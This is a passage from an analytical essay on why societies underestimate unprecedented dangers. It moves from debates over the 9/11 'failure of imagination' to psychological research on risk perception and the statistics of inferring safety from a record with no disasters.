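Rice's chronology also shows that the government did act on warnings about attacks abroad. In June the State Department issued a worldwide caution. In July the counterterrorism group suspended non-essential travel by its staff, and the CIA worked with foreign services to disrupt attacks in Paris, Rome and Turkey. Rice was defending the administration, but if her account is broadly right, government leaders could act on warnings when the expected attack resembled earlier ones.

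Clarke was more critical. In a clip that CNN (2004) broadcast before Rice testified to the Commission, he said he had repeatedly called al-Qaeda an urgent problem and added, "I don't think it was ever treated that way."

Leaders have often ignored warnings. In *Surprise Attack*, Betts (1982) argued from mid-twentieth-century cases that surprise attacks succeed because political leaders disbelieve the warnings, not because intelligence services fail to give them. Stalin had abundant evidence in 1941 that Germany would invade, but believed he could prevent the attack by avoiding defensive measures that might look provocative. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* cites research by Borer, Twining and Burkett on the Korean War, the Tet Offensive in Vietnam and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In each case, American agencies gave clear warning, but presidents and defence officials largely failed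 to recognise it because it conflicted with the policies they were pursuing.

A leader like Stalin can picture an attack and still have a reason not to believe in it. Such a motive is harder to find in Washington in 2001, because no important policy depended on al-Qaeda being harmless. Officials had other problems to deal with, and how much attention they gave al-Qaeda depended on how much damage they thought it could do. This is why the Commission tied the failure of policy to the failure of imagination. Hoffman's explanation and the Commission's overlap more than they first appear to, because leaders who think a threat is modest will not make it a high priority.

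According to *In Defense of Irrelevance*, George's review of Pillar's 2011 book, Pillar called it nonsense to accuse the intelligence agencies of poor imagination. The agencies had identified al-Qaeda early, directed collection at it and reported seriously on it, which Pillar considered "a model of how strategic warning ought to work". He thought the Commission's staff overlooked many of these reports and made too much of the missing national estimate. George added that no policymaker had thought it necessary to ask for one.

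Pillar was defending an office he had helped to run, but his 2002 testimony contains good evidence for a version of the diagnosis he rejects. After the 1995 estimate named civil aviation as a target, the FAA arranged special briefings at which senior CIA and FBI specialists tried to persuade the aviation industry that domestic flights needed more security. Pillar said they were competing with many years in which terrorism had barely touched domestic flights. He concluded that a nation's willingness to pay for expensive precautions depends more on past tragedies than on projections of threats that have not yet materialised. That is a failure of imagination in the sense used here, but by the people who were warned rather than the analysts.

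### A known man with a visa

The political scientist Amy Zegart blames institutions. In *Spying Blind*, based partly on interviews with more than 70 senior officials, she found that political leaders knew well that terrorism was a danger and that the intelligence agencies needed reform. They failed to achieve it because the agencies resisted, politicians and career officials had little to gain from reform, and American government divides power among so many bodies. By her count, the CIA and FBI missed 23 opportunities to disrupt the plot.

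One of the clearest cases involved Khalid al-Mihdhar, who later helped hijack the flight that hit the Pentagon. The Wilson Center describes the case in its account of a talk by Zegart. In January 2000 the CIA watched al-Qaeda operatives meet in Malaysia and learned that al-Mihdhar had a multiple-entry US visa. He used it, got a driving licence and began flying lessons. The CIA did not share the information with other agencies until 19 days before the attacks.

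Putting al-Mihdhar on a watch list as a suspected terrorist would have been enough to stop him at the border, and nobody had to imagine what kind of attack he had in mind to do that. In *Unintelligent Design*, published in The National Interest, Pillar agrees that the watch-list lapses were failures of execution, but disagrees that they show a need for reorganisation. He blames officers who were careless with existing procedures, or so swamped with reports that they could miss something in a moment of inattention.

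The meeting in Malaysia took place just after the millennium alert of December 1999, when agencies were already on edge. Since the lapse happened even then, greater alarm would probably not have prevented it, though a defender of the Commission might argue that the same officers would have been more careful if they had pictured thousands of deaths. The Commission classed such lapses as failures of management, so its mistake, if it made one, was ranking imagination above management.

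### What foiled plots had in common

Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, thought investigators drew the wrong lessons because they mostly studied attacks that succeeded. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) used press reports, government statements and court records to collect 176 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets between 1987 and October 2010. Fifteen were attempted and failed, the plotters called off nine, and the cause was unclear in 24. The authorities or other outside forces stopped the remaining 128. Dahl looked for what had led to the discovery of each of these plots, and some had more than one source.

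| What helped to stop the plot | Planned or aimed at the US (89 plots) | Overseas (39 plots) |
|---|---|---|
| Informants, undercover agents or tips from the public | 66 | 14 |
| Intelligence or security operations abroad | 7 | 22 |
| Intercepted calls, emails or internet activity | 11 | 6 |
| Interrogation of detainees | 7 | 4 |
| Chance encounters with police or other officials | 8 | 1 |
| Other police work | 6 | 2 |
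| Threats the plotters made in public | 5 | 0 |

Dahl concluded that officials usually stop a plot because somebody has told them what specific people are planning, and seldom because a brilliant analyst has connected scattered clues. In 2006, for example, a shop assistant in New Jersey watched a video that a customer wanted copied to DVD, saw men firing what looked like automatic rifles, and called the police. The FBI put two informants into the group and later arrested its members for plotting to attack the army base at Fort Dix.

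As Dahl acknowledged, a study of failed plots alone cannot show what makes plots fail. Informants or tips featured in 66 of the 89 foiled domestic plots, or 74 per cent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 other domestic attacks had succeeded and that the authorities had informants or tips in 15 of them. Then 81 per cent of the plots with informants or tips would have failed (66 of 81), compared with 82 per cent of those without (23 of 28). Plots would have failed about as often with informants or tips as without them, even though these sources featured in about three-quarters of the foiled plots.

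Dahl's paired cases partly address this problem. In the Belfer Center's 2008 policy brief *Preventing Terrorist Attacks*, he compares the 1993 bombing of the World Trade Center with a plot a few months later to bomb the United Nations, a federal building and two road tunnels. The same agencies that missed the first plot stopped the later one. The FBI had an informant in the later group and arrested the men while they were mixing fuel and fertiliser in steel drums. Dahl thinks the agencies succeeded the second time because the earlier bombing had pushed the police to look for similar groups and made senior officials willing to listen.

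Dahl's 2013 book, *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, extended the comparison to Pearl Harbor and the Battle of Midway six months later, when the US Navy surprised the Japanese. He found that prevention needs both precise warning and leaders who are receptive to it. In a review of the book, Sculerati, a retired air force colonel, points out that the military and terrorist cases differ in another way. Commanders are used to acting on incomplete information, while law enforcement officials need evidence that will stand up in court and often discard ambiguous information.

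Only half of Dahl's argument refutes the imagination thesis, though he presents all of it as a refutation. His finding about precise intelligence suggests that red teams and clever analysts are less useful than informants, at least against plots with guns and bombs. But his finding about receptive leaders is close to the Commission's own argument. Officials listened in the summer of 1993 because a truck bomb had just gone off in New York. Dahl's comparison doesn't explain how to get them to listen before the first attack of a new kind.

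The Moussaoui case suggests that both conditions mattered. Agents in Minneapolis had a suspect in custody, which is much closer to Dahl's precise intelligence than a theory about aircraft is, but they did not have proof. Headquarters was not receptive, and the agent there dismissed the possibility of the attack the supervisor had named.

### Can the diagnosis be tested?

People can describe almost any surprise as a failure of imagination afterwards. Jensen compared official findings on Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, and listed lack of imagination as a fault common to all three. His evidence in Katrina's case was that the secretary of homeland security had classed the storm as an "incident of national significance" instead of a catastrophe, so federal agencies waited for the states to ask for help. But Americans had long experience of hurricanes,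 and if the phrase covers this mistake too, it means little more than that somebody underestimated something.

"Failure of imagination" is also a convenient phrase, because nobody gets dismissed for lacking imagination. Posner, quoted by Anderson, complained of the commissioners' "misguided quest for unanimity". The five Republicans and five Democrats could all agree that imagination had been lacking under two presidents. Pillar suspected a more partisan motive. According to George, he thought that Philip Zelikow, the Commission's executive director and a co-author of Rice's, wanted to protect the administration by blaming the intelligence agencies.

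The commissioners replied that they had set out to explain the attacks, not to assign individual blame. The CIA's inspector general did consider individuals, and in 2005 recommended that an accountability board review the performance of several officials. Even if the commissioners had a motive for choosing their diagnosis, that would not make it wrong.

The diagnosis can be tested once it is divided into the four forms, because each should leave different traces in documents written before the attacks. If nobody had thought of the event, the documents should not mention it. If people dismissed it, the documents should mention it and give a reason for rejecting it. If people underestimated it, the documents should show expected losses that were too low and precautions that were too small. If people failed to act, the documents should contain proposals that nobody followed up. None of these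 tests depends on hindsight about which warnings were important.

**Absence** fails the test for the government as a whole, because the written record mentions suicide hijacking too often.

**Dismissal** is easy to show. The FAA's analysts and the military exercise planners recorded their reasons for rejecting the idea, and the FBI agent at headquarters rejected it without giving a reason.

**Underestimation** is an accurate diagnosis, with a qualification. Officials underestimated al-Qaeda, but the chemical and biological exercises show that some of them could imagine mass deaths on American soil. They misjudged how many people terrorists could kill with ordinary means.

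Inaction has the most documentary support, but it reveals the least about imagination, because agencies also fail to act when they lack money, staff or legal authority. The best evidence that the strangeness of the threat played a part is that analysts applied the standard warning methods to unconventional weapons but not to aircraft used as weapons. A lack of staff or a leftover Cold War structure cannot easily explain the difference, because it would have hampered work on both threats. A likelier explanation is that unconventional weapons were more familiar, since a Japanese cult had released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995.

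The diagnosis therefore fits the neglected defences against suicide hijacking much better than it fits the failure to stop al-Mihdhar, which was a lapse in routine work. Judging whether the failure of imagination was the most important one would require knowing which failures, if corrected, would have prevented the attacks. But Zegart (2004) wrote in *September 11th and the Adaptation Failure of American Intelligence Agencies* that no one will ever know whether anything could have prevented them.

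## Why do people discount dangers they have never experienced?

According to Pillar, the American aviation industry was hard to alarm about terrorism because domestic flights had suffered so little of it. Psychologists have found several reasons why people might discount such a danger: examples may not come to mind, the event may be hard to picture, it may be missing from the list of things that could go wrong, or people may have been safe so far. But some of the same psychologists found that people exaggerate certain rare dangers, so unfamiliarity alone doesn't determine whether people underestimate or overestimate a danger.

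### Judging by what comes to mind

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The habit is often sensible, because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones. It misleads people when an event is easy to remember for some other reason, such as fame or drama.

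In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) reported ten studies with about 1,500 people. In one, they played students a recording of 39 names. Some students heard the names of 19 very famous women and 20 less famous men, and others heard a list with the sexes swapped. When 99 of the students were asked whether the list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names. Another 86 students wrote down the names they could remember, recalling on average 12.3 of the 19 famous names and 8.4 of the 20 others.

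A better-known study in the same paper is less convincing. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether the letters K, L, N, R and V appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, supposedly because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. However, all five came from the only eight consonants that are more common in third place. Anyone who assumed that consonants usually come first would have made the same mistake without recalling any words. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased Due to Availability?*, tested a wider range of letters and found that people's estimates roughly followed the true frequencies, without the bias that availability predicts.

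Other psychologists have tested whether the feeling of ease itself affects people's judgements. *The availability heuristic revisited* describes an experiment in which 28 students gave the lowest estimates of frequency when they believed that something irrelevant was helping them to remember, and the highest when they believed it was getting in their way. They seem to have treated ease as evidence and corrected for outside help. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2017) pooled the many studies of this effect, in which people typically list either a few examples or many and then make a judgement. They found a moderate effect, and the feeling of ease accounted for about a third to a half of it.

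Tversky and Kahneman needed questions with correct answers, so none of their ten original studies dealt with an event that had never happened. They conjectured that people judge a unique event by trying to think of a story that leads to it from the present, and treat the event as impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story occurs to them. They also suggested that people who have one convincing story find it harder to think of others, and that people in a conflict tend to credit the opponent with less initiative and imagination than themselves.

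The Federal Aviation Administration's analysts may have reasoned like this in 1999, when they judged suicide hijacking unlikely. But they had some intelligence to support their expectation that hijackers would bargain, so it is hard to tell how much of their mistake came from failing to think of alternatives.

### Trying to picture the event

If people judge an event by how easily they can picture it, asking them to picture it should make it seem more likely. Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested this before the 1976 US presidential election by asking 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning thought his victory was more likely than students who imagined Ford winning did. Some students also had to explain the result they imagined, but this made no further difference, which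 suggests that picturing the event mattered more than explaining it.

The evidence is modest. Dividing the 97 students by candidate and by whether they gave an explanation leaves only about two dozen in each group. In a second experiment, Carroll asked 93 students to imagine a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but their predictions of the team's record showed no such effect.

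A threat without precedent may be hard to imagine, and that difficulty can make it seem less likely. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) describes an experiment in which students read about a disease. For some, the symptoms were familiar, such as tiredness, muscle aches and headaches. For others, they were hard to picture, such as a vague sense of disorientation and an inflamed liver. Some students in each group also tried to imagine having the disease. Imagining the familiar symptoms made students think they were more likely to catch it, but those who struggled to imagine the obscure symptoms thought it less likely than those who had only read about them.

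If the result carries over to policy, an official who tries and fails to picture a strange threat may become more confident that it will not happen. Schelling's planners had never tried, whereas these students became more sceptical after trying.

The effect may also depend on a person's age. One of the Covid-19 studies listed in MCAB Lab's *Imagination exercise helps people get a grip on real pandemic risks* (2021) found that imagining a personal scenario raised the perceived risk of passing on the virus only among older adults.

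### Causes missing from the list

Engineers often analyse a possible failure by drawing a fault tree, a diagram that divides the failure into types of cause and then into more specific causes. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) studied whether people notice when a tree leaves out important causes, using the everyday example of a car that will not start.

The full tree had six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh called "all other problems". The researchers asked 93 students to divide every 100 starting failures among the seven branches. On average, the students assigned 7.8 failures to "all other problems" and 39.0 to the starting system, ignition and mischief combined. Another group saw a tree without those three branches. If they had noticed what was missing, they should have put it all under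 "all other problems", which would then have received:

7.8 + 39.0 = 46.8

They assigned it only 14.0. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports this result with those of two other groups, one of them professional car mechanics.

| Who saw the shortened tree | Branches removed | What "all other problems" should have received | What it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8 | 14.0 |
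| 26 students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1 | 21.5 |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, but Slovic and colleagues considered them almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students were. That seems a little harsh, because when the same three branches were missing, the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing failures to "all other problems", while the students moved about a sixth. But there were only 16 mechanics, with 13 more in the comparison group, so the difference may be due to chance.

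In a second study, which repeated the result, Slovic and colleagues found that people who saw a shortened tree also thought the car less likely to fail at all. People may have filed some of the missing faults under the remaining branches, for example by blaming the battery for a fault in the starter. In the first group of students, the battery's share did rise from 26.4 to 43.2. But refiling cannot explain the lower estimate of failure, because moving causes between branches leaves the total unchanged.

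The lower total matters for unprecedented threats because a planner can assess every item on a list correctly and still underestimate the overall danger if something is missing. How a list divides up causes also affects people's estimates. Slovic and colleagues found that people attributed about 30 per cent more failures to the same set of problems when it appeared as two branches instead of one.

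### Learning from a safe record

People often learn about a risk by living with it, and most of the time nothing goes wrong. *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004) compared this way of learning with reading a description of the odds. In the study, 100 students at the Technion in Haifa chose between pairs of gambles for small amounts of real money. Half of them read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons, one for each gamble. Each click showed an outcome drawn at random from that button's gamble, and students could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for money.

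One choice was between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. The gamble was slightly worse on average:

0.10 × 32 = 3.2

Of the students who read the odds, 64 per cent took the certain loss, compared with 28 per cent of those who learned by clicking. The pattern was the same for rare gains. When the better gamble was a 2.5 per cent chance of winning 32 points, 64 per cent chose it after reading the odds, but only 12 per cent did after clicking. Over six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points.

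Part of the explanation is simple statistics. If an event has probability *p* on each try, the chance of never seeing it in *n* tries is:

P(never seen) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The students typically clicked only about 15 times in total across the two buttons. Someone who clicks seven times on a button with a 10 per cent chance of a large loss has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the loss. Hertwig and colleagues found that, on average across the problems, 78 per cent of the students saw the rare event less often than expected from its true probability.

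Fox and Hadar (2006), in *"Decisions from experience" = sampling error + prospect theory*, argued that this bad luck in sampling explained almost the whole result. Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory holds that people give small probabilities too much weight when they make choices. When Fox and Hadar reanalysed the original data using the frequencies each student had seen, most choices fitted the theory. They also repeated the experiment with 46 students and asked them to estimate the odds. The estimates closely matched what the students had seen, with a median correlation of 0.97, so on this account the students reasoned well from misleading samples.

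Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, replied that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. The largest review, *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018), gives each side some support. It covers more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. By its simplest measure, the average gap between the two ways of learning was 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than the original 36. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe and nearly disappeared when both were risky. Small samples were the largest cause, but some of the gap remained when researchers had largely eliminated sampling error.

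The best remedy depends on which explanation is right. If people discount rare dangers only because they have seen too few examples, better statistics should correct the error. Statistics may help less if people discount rare events even after seeing a fair sample.

Driving is an everyday example. Americans in the 1970s had a fatal accident about once in every 3.5 million trips, so a driver who never wore a seat belt would almost always get home safely. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, the chance of being killed was roughly 1 in 100, and the chance of at least one disabling injury was about 1 in 3. In a pilot study, Slovic and colleagues found that people who considered the lifetime figures viewed seat belts more favourably than people who considered a single trip. The researchers didn't establish whether the people shown lifetime figures went on to wear seat belts.

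### Floods and fading memories

In *Hazard and Choice Perception in Flood Plain Management* (1962), the geographer Robert Kates studied how people living and working on flood plains thought about the danger, and called them "very much prisoners of their experience". In the passage that Tversky and Kahneman quote, he observed that recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought worth worrying about. The managers knew that rivers flood, but they underestimated the danger. The writer Nassim Taleb later used the term "the Lucretius problem" for this mistake of taking the worst event on record as the worst that can happen.

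The formula for unseen events shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a river has a 1 per cent chance of a very large flood each year. Somebody who has lived beside it for 30 years still has a 74 per cent chance of never having seen one:

0.99³⁰ ≈ 0.74

Engineers can make experience even more misleading by preventing the smaller floods. Dams and levees give people a false sense of security and encourage them to build on the flood plain, according to research that Slovic and colleagues cite. Floods then happen less often but do so much more damage that the average yearly loss is larger than before.

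People take more precautions after seeing a disaster, but the effect fades. Slovic and colleagues report that Americans bought far more earthquake insurance after a quake and then steadily less as their memories faded. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), the economist Justin Gallagher studied national records of flood insurance policies and large regional floods. After a flood, the number of policies in the affected communities rose by about 9 per cent, then fell back to its earlier level over roughly nine years. In communities that had not flooded but received the same television stations as ones that had, the number of policies rose about a third as much.

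Buying insurance after a flood can be reasonable, since the flood may show that the risk is higher than people thought. Dropping it a few years later is harder to justify, because several dry years provide very little evidence about a once-in-a-century flood. Gallagher found the pattern most consistent with people forgetting past floods or not knowing about them. The response in unflooded communities suggests that seeing a disaster on the news can partly substitute for living through it.

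Insurance purchases involve real money, so they are better evidence about behaviour than students' choices between gambles. They are less useful for explaining that behaviour, because insurance records do not show what people believed about the risk.

### Rare dangers that people exaggerate

Some of the same psychologists also found that people overestimated rare dangers. In *Judged frequency of lethal events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked college students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, to estimate how many people in the United States died each year from each of 41 causes. Participants generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones.

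| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimated deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 183 |
| Tornado | 99 | 564 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 5,582 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 1,476 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 7,109 |

These estimates depend partly on how the researchers asked the question. They told these participants that about 50,000 Americans died each year in motor accidents. Other participants, who were told instead that 1,000 died from electrocution, gave estimates that were lower by up to a factor of five for some causes. The low figure for homicide in the table is therefore hard to interpret by itself. People's ranking of homicide above diabetes, which killed about twice as many, is more informative.

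Slovic and colleagues traced such errors partly to the news. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicide did, but two American newspapers ran only about a third as many articles about diseases as about homicide. Even after allowing for the true death rates, people's estimates closely followed the number of deaths each paper reported, with correlations of 0.89 and 0.85. Editors may have been responding to what readers already cared about, so the correlations do not show that the papers caused the errors. Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants about the bias and instructed them to avoid it, but this did not help much.

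Nuclear power seems to contradict the idea that people discount dangers without precedent. In the late 1970s, many of its opponents expected a serious reactor accident in their lifetimes and thought it could kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people, though no reactor accident had killed nearly that many. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people associated reactors with nuclear weapons, since they did not feel the same dread about medical X-rays, which also involve radiation. The opponents may therefore have had nuclear weapons in mind as a precedent.

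Slovic and colleagues thought that vivid images could exaggerate the public's fears, but that the same habits of mind could keep experts from seeing possible failures. They did not conclude that the opponents were wrong about the overall risk. They also warned that merely discussing an unlikely accident can make it seem more likely, which is a problem for anyone who uses scenarios to prepare for unfamiliar threats.

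### When to expect neglect or exaggeration

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because whether people overestimate or underestimate a danger depends largely on how it comes to their attention. The participants who overestimated deaths from botulism were shown the word "botulism," while the students who saw a shortened fault tree were given no reminder of the missing causes.

| How people encounter the danger | Likely error | Main evidence |
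|---|---|---|
| Nobody mentions it. | Neglect | Shortened fault trees |
| They have faced it repeatedly without harm. | Neglect | Gambles learned by clicking, flood plains |
| They try to picture it and find this difficult. | Neglect | The disease with obscure symptoms |
| They read a small probability and then choose. | Too much weight | Gambles with stated odds |
| It is dramatic, dreaded or often in the news. | Exaggeration | Estimates of deaths, fears of nuclear power |

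This would explain why the US government in the 1990s rehearsed for chemical and biological attacks, which people dreaded and often discussed, but gave little thought to suicide hijacking. The explanation is plausible, but it was easy to come up with after the event. Most of the evidence also comes from students, who, unlike officials, had no staff, files or professional duty to consider unlikely threats.

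People can also go from neglecting a new danger to exaggerating it, even though its probability has not changed. They may not consider it at all until someone describes it, and if the description is vivid, they may then think of little else.

### Knowing without believing

In *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002), roughly "For an enlightened catastrophism", the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argues that people fail to act mainly because they don't believe a catastrophe is coming, even when they know it is. If so, removing their uncertainty would not be enough to make them act. He criticizes the precautionary principle, the policy of guarding against serious harms before the science is certain, for treating lack of knowledge as the main obstacle.

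Dupuy draws on the philosopher Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a war between France and Germany had seemed both probable and impossible. Once the war broke out, it soon seemed an ordinary part of the world. In Dupuy's view, a catastrophe does not seem truly possible until it happens, and by then it is too late to prevent it. He therefore proposes that people treat the catastrophe as a fixed part of the future, so that it seems real enough to make them work to avoid it. This is paradoxical, because if they succeed, the future they treated as fixed will never arrive.

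Most of the experiments do not test this claim. Carroll and Sherman and their colleagues asked people how likely an event was. People who give a low answer think the event is unlikely, so they are not failing to believe something they know. The students who learned by clicking did not know the true odds, and the people who saw a shortened fault tree did not know what was missing.

Experiments that combine a description with experience come closer. Psychologists have offered people choices with exact odds, such as a certain loss of 1 point or a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20, and let them choose repeatedly and see the results. People tend to prefer the certain loss at first, but within about five rounds they favour the gamble. Although they still know the odds, a few lucky rounds seem to affect their choices more. This resembles Dupuy's gap between knowledge and belief, but the stakes are tiny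 and both options have the same average outcome.

People may also fail to act on a danger they fully believe in because protection is expensive or because they expect somebody else to pay for it. To test Dupuy's claim, researchers would need to compare people who have lived through a particular kind of loss with people who have not. Both groups would have to accept the same probability of the same future loss and be able to protect themselves at the same cost. If those without the experience still did less to protect themselves, what they knew about the odds could not explain the difference.

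## How much does it prove that something has never happened?

People are often right to discount a danger that nobody has experienced. If surgeons have performed an operation 100,000 times without a particular complication, a patient has little reason to fear it. Statisticians can estimate how much reassurance a clean record gives. The estimate depends mainly on how many real opportunities the event has had to occur, and a new kind of threat may have had hardly any.

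### Two rules for a clean record

Suppose an event could have happened on each of *n* occasions, or trials, and never did. Suppose also that its chance of happening, *p*, was the same on every trial and that no trial affected another. Observers know *n* but not *p*.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace estimated the chance of the event on the next trial by assuming that, before any trials, every value of *p* between 0 and 1 was equally likely. His answer follows from a simple picture:

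1. Put *p* at a random point on a line from 0 to 1.
2. For each trial, drop another random point on the line. The event happens if this point lands to the left of *p*, which has probability *p*.
3. After *n* trials without the event, all *n* points lie to the right of *p*.
4. The next point is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 2 places in the order from left to right. The event happens only if it takes the first place.

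The chance on the next trial is therefore:

1/(n + 2)

The other rule gives an upper limit by asking how large *p* could be before a clean record became surprising. The chance of *n* trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this at 5 per cent gives the exact limit, and a good approximation when *n* is large:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Any larger value of *p* would produce a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time. Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to fellow surgeons when some were claiming no deaths or complications in keyhole operations. They advised using it only when *n* is above 30. For smaller numbers, Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies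 transitioning therapies*, recommended the exact formula, and warned researchers against calling a treatment harmless just because a handful of patients had come to no harm.

If a disaster has not happened in 25 years, Laplace's rule puts its chance next year at 1 in 27, or about 4 per cent. The same record is compatible with an annual chance as high as about 11 per cent, the exact upper limit at 95 per cent confidence. On Laplace's assumption, the chance of at least one disaster in the next 25 years is 25 in 51, or nearly even.

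The space shuttle had a record of almost this length. It had flown 24 times without losing a crew when Challenger exploded in January 1986. The philosopher Huw Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA's managers told the inquiry they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. If the engineers were right, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row was still 79 per cent:

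0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.79

The safe flights could therefore hardly distinguish between the two figures, though one was a thousand times the other.

### Starting from nothing

| Trials without the event | Laplace's estimate for the next trial | Exact 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 95% |
| 3 | 20% | 63% |
| 10 | 8% | 26% |
| 25 | 4% | 11% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |

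A new technology starts in the top row. The 50 per cent there is only Laplace's starting assumption, with no evidence added, so it is no reason to expect a disaster. The limit of 100 per cent means that experience has not yet ruled anything out. The fact that a new technology has never caused a catastrophe is therefore almost no evidence about whether it will.

People can overestimate *n* by counting years, or cases of a different kind, instead of real opportunities for the event to happen. When the Federal Aviation Administration's analysts judged suicide hijacking unlikely in 1999, they had records of hundreds of past hijackings, but none by al-Qaeda, so *n* for that group was zero.

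When *n* is small, the estimate depends heavily on prior beliefs. Laplace's starting assumption is unrealistic for most disasters, because it gives even odds that *p* is above one half. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (2002), by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, discusses a new contrast agent, which radiologists inject to make scans clearer. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8 per cent on the risk. But doctors knew that the old agent caused such reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. Starting from the belief that the new agent was probably similar, the researchers got a limit of 0.11 per cent.

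They also warn that a deliberately cautious estimate can backfire. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a trial screening programme for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule of three's high limit for the false-alarm rate lowered the calculated chance that she was ill to 1.8 per cent, from 5.3 per cent with the researchers' best estimate.

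Understanding a process can matter more than counting its past outcomes. Laplace used his rule to calculate the chance that the sun would rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of sunrises, but added that the chance was far greater for anyone who understood what makes it rise. Such knowledge can also make a clean record less reassuring, as when an engineer finds a crack in a bridge that has never collapsed.

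### The worst event so far

Many dangers have happened before but could be worse next time. Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem after the Roman poet who wrote that a fool believes the tallest mountain he has seen is the tallest in the world. Parrish's *How Not To Assess Risk* reprints a passage in which Taleb criticizes risk managers for treating the worst recession or war on record as the worst case. They overlook that this event was worse than anything on record when it happened. One of Taleb's examples is the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, whose builders, he says, prepared for the worst past earthquake and did not imagine a much worse one.

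*A Simple Black Swan Proof*, a blog post responding to Taleb, makes a short argument that uses no statistics. Either the worst event ever has already happened, or a worse one is still to come. Unless people are certain that it has already happened, the severity they expect of the worst event ever should be greater than that of the worst so far.

That is true, but it doesn't tell a planner how likely a worse event is. The mathematics of records does. Suppose the size of each year's largest flood is an independent draw from the same distribution. Among *n* + 1 such draws, each is equally likely to be the largest, so the chance that the last one sets a record is:

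1/(n + 1)

As Krug, in *Records in a changing world*, explains, the result holds whatever the distribution. After 100 years of measurements, the chance of a record flood next year is just under 1 per cent. A planner who is worried only about next year can therefore treat the old record as a fairly safe ceiling. Over longer periods it is a poor one. The same reasoning gives the chance that the next *m* years will bring something worse than the past *n*:

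m/(n + m)

For a power station that will run for 50 years beside a river with 100 years of records, this is 50/150, or one in three.

The designer can't use the formula to work out how high to build the wall, because the size of the next record does depend on the distribution. *Record-breaking extremes in a warming climate* (Fischer, Bador and colleagues, 2025) calls extremes that beat the old record by a large margin "record-shattering".

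These results also assume that the underlying process stays the same. In an unchanging climate, heat records become rarer as measurements accumulate. After 30 years of temperature data, each calendar day would have a 1 in 30 chance of setting a new high, or about 12 records a year. *Record-breaking temperatures reveal a warming climate* (2010) found that European weather stations set about 17 on average in 2005, and attributed about 5 of them to warming. Krug notes that under a steady trend, the chance of a new record eventually levels off.

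Records also keep coming if the number of trials grows. Suppose use of a technology doubles every year. At the end of any year, slightly more than half of all use to date took place in that year, so there is about an even chance that the worst accident so far did too, even if each use is no more dangerous than before. Long experience with a technology when few people used it is therefore a poor guide to the worst accident that can happen when many do.

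### When the argument for safety may be wrong

Without a useful record, experts have to calculate a danger from theory, and they sometimes arrive at extremely small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is the chance of catastrophe only if the expert's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

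P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of catastrophe is, say, 1 in 1,000. Then:

P(X) ≈ 0.000000001 + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

The result is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the report is wrong.

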